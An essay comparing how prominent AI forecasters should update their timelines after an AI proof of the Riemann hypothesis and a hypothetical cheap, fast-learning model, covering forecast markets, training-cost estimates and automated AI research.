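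Yudkowsky now reads the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a serious warning. He called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as an early sign of danger, and argued that the methods behind it should work for anything with a definite test, including improvements to AI itself. In 2021 he was more doubtful, saying that the problem might turn out to be unfairly easy for the techniques of the time, while great gaps still separated them from general intelligence. His earlier caution deserves some weight because he expressed it before he knew the outcome.

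Williams raises the opposing possibility that the ability to prove such theorems does not extend far beyond mathematics and code. A model could then settle the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch AI's tests on its own employees' work support this possibility so far.

The proof is much better evidence that people had misjudged AI's ability in mathematics. A week earlier, the Metaculus forecast for a solution was around 2035, and as recently as July it was in the 2040s. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay institute's million-dollar prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz notes that many people on Metaculus don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Even so, Metaculus forecasters seem to have changed their forecasts too little after the results of May, September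 and October.

Claude did no better when asked about the chance of such a proof within 40 days. It gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later decided that its main error was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask whether something will happen next month if it may already have happened.

Traders then moved the other way, and within a week they had raised the probability on real-money markets that P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science, would be settled before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, as if the Riemann proof were 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP will soon be settled as in one where it won't. Mowshowitz thought the traders had overreacted, but also that 5% had been too low.

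### What forecasters watch now

The best-known forecasters of 2025 and 2026 disagree less about what models can do than about which ability or event everything else depends on, so they react to different news.

The AI Futures Project watches task trends and the automation of AI research. Its model first extends the trend in METR's task time horizons to the point where AI could do all the programming at a leading AI company. It then estimates how much faster research would go from there, as AI also gets better at choosing which experiments to run and as computing power for those experiments becomes the limit. A change in the doubling time of task horizons changes the first part of the forecast. A measurement of how much AI is speeding up research changes the second, as METR's report on Anthropic did in November 2026.

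The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose December 2025 essay gave the example of the biologist and the macrophages, watches for learning on the job, meaning the ability to pick up context, learn from mistakes and improve over months. AI companies were paying experts to prepare practice material for one office skill after another. Patel took this as a sign that human-like learning was not close, because a model that could learn as a new employee does would not need most of that material. He expected early versions fairly soon, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

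In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan focus on institutions. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, because both must change how they work before a new capability makes much difference. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

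On this view, the Riemann proof should change a forecast little, because AI was already strong at tasks whose results a computer can check. It counts for more in the AI Futures Project's forecast, since much of AI research also has measurable results. Patel has reason to change his forecast only if Claude was learning the problem over those weeks as a colleague would, and Alpöge's account does not settle whether it was.

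These forecasters also have different events in mind. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is for AI that outperforms the best human research teams, while Kapoor and colleagues are concerned with effects on society as a whole. Both could be right, because a company might automate its research in 2027 while a hospital might still be arguing in 2040 about who is liable for AI's mistakes.

### How far would a small fast learner move each of them?

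Christiano's threshold can be used to calculate how low a training cost would have to be to surprise a forecaster. By Cotra's formula, a billion-parameter model that learns from hour-long episodes would have cost $32 million to train in 2020. Threefold improvement each year for six years would reduce that to about $44,000. To be worth more than a fourfold increase in compute, a new method would have to cost less than $11,000 at 2020 prices. For a model that learns a trade from month-long episodes, the same calculation gives a limit of about $8 million. These figures assume that the cost of learning from slow feedback has fallen as quickly as the cost of training in general, which nobody has measured.

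If a small team beat those prices, Christiano would have to revise much of his view. He said in 2021 that teams of 10 or 20 people finding hundredfold improvements close to transformative AI would be very far from his picture. Yudkowsky would be less surprised, because his view allows for such discoveries without predicting any particular one. He might count the learner as one of the few big insights that had been missing, in which case fewer would remain.

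The AI Futures Project's forecasters already expect 2027, so even a spectacular result could bring their median forward by only about a year. The result could matter more to what happens after that. If researchers can test ideas about learning on models that cost $11,000, they can run many more experiments on the same computers, and a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research less than the forecasters' model assumes.

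Patel would have to change his forecast the most, because the model would have the ability he considers missing, at human level and several years ahead of his estimate. How much he should change it depends on the result. He already expected partial versions, so by Shah's argument a model that learned board games in an afternoon should hardly affect him. A model that became as useful as a new employee after a month in an accounts department would remove most of his reason for expecting a delay of five to ten years. He could still doubt whether the method works in larger models and in other jobs.

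A small model that learns quickly should also change Kapoor and colleagues' forecasts, though by less. A model that learns an office's unwritten habits by working there would save its buyer much of the cost of adapting the software, which is one of the things that slow adoption. Licensing, settling liability and reorganising work would take as long as before. Narayanan has also said in advance that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would count against his view. It seems reasonable for him to shift his expectations for the economy by some years, but a shift of decades would require evidence that organisations were changing faster too.

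The absence of a small fast learner should also affect these forecasters unequally. The AI Futures Project's model never relied on one, so another year without it should barely change their forecast. Patel, however, expects human-level learning on the job within about a decade, though not necessarily in small models. If the early versions he anticipated fail to appear by 2028 or so, he should move his forecast later, and by more than he would have moved it earlier if they had arrived on time.
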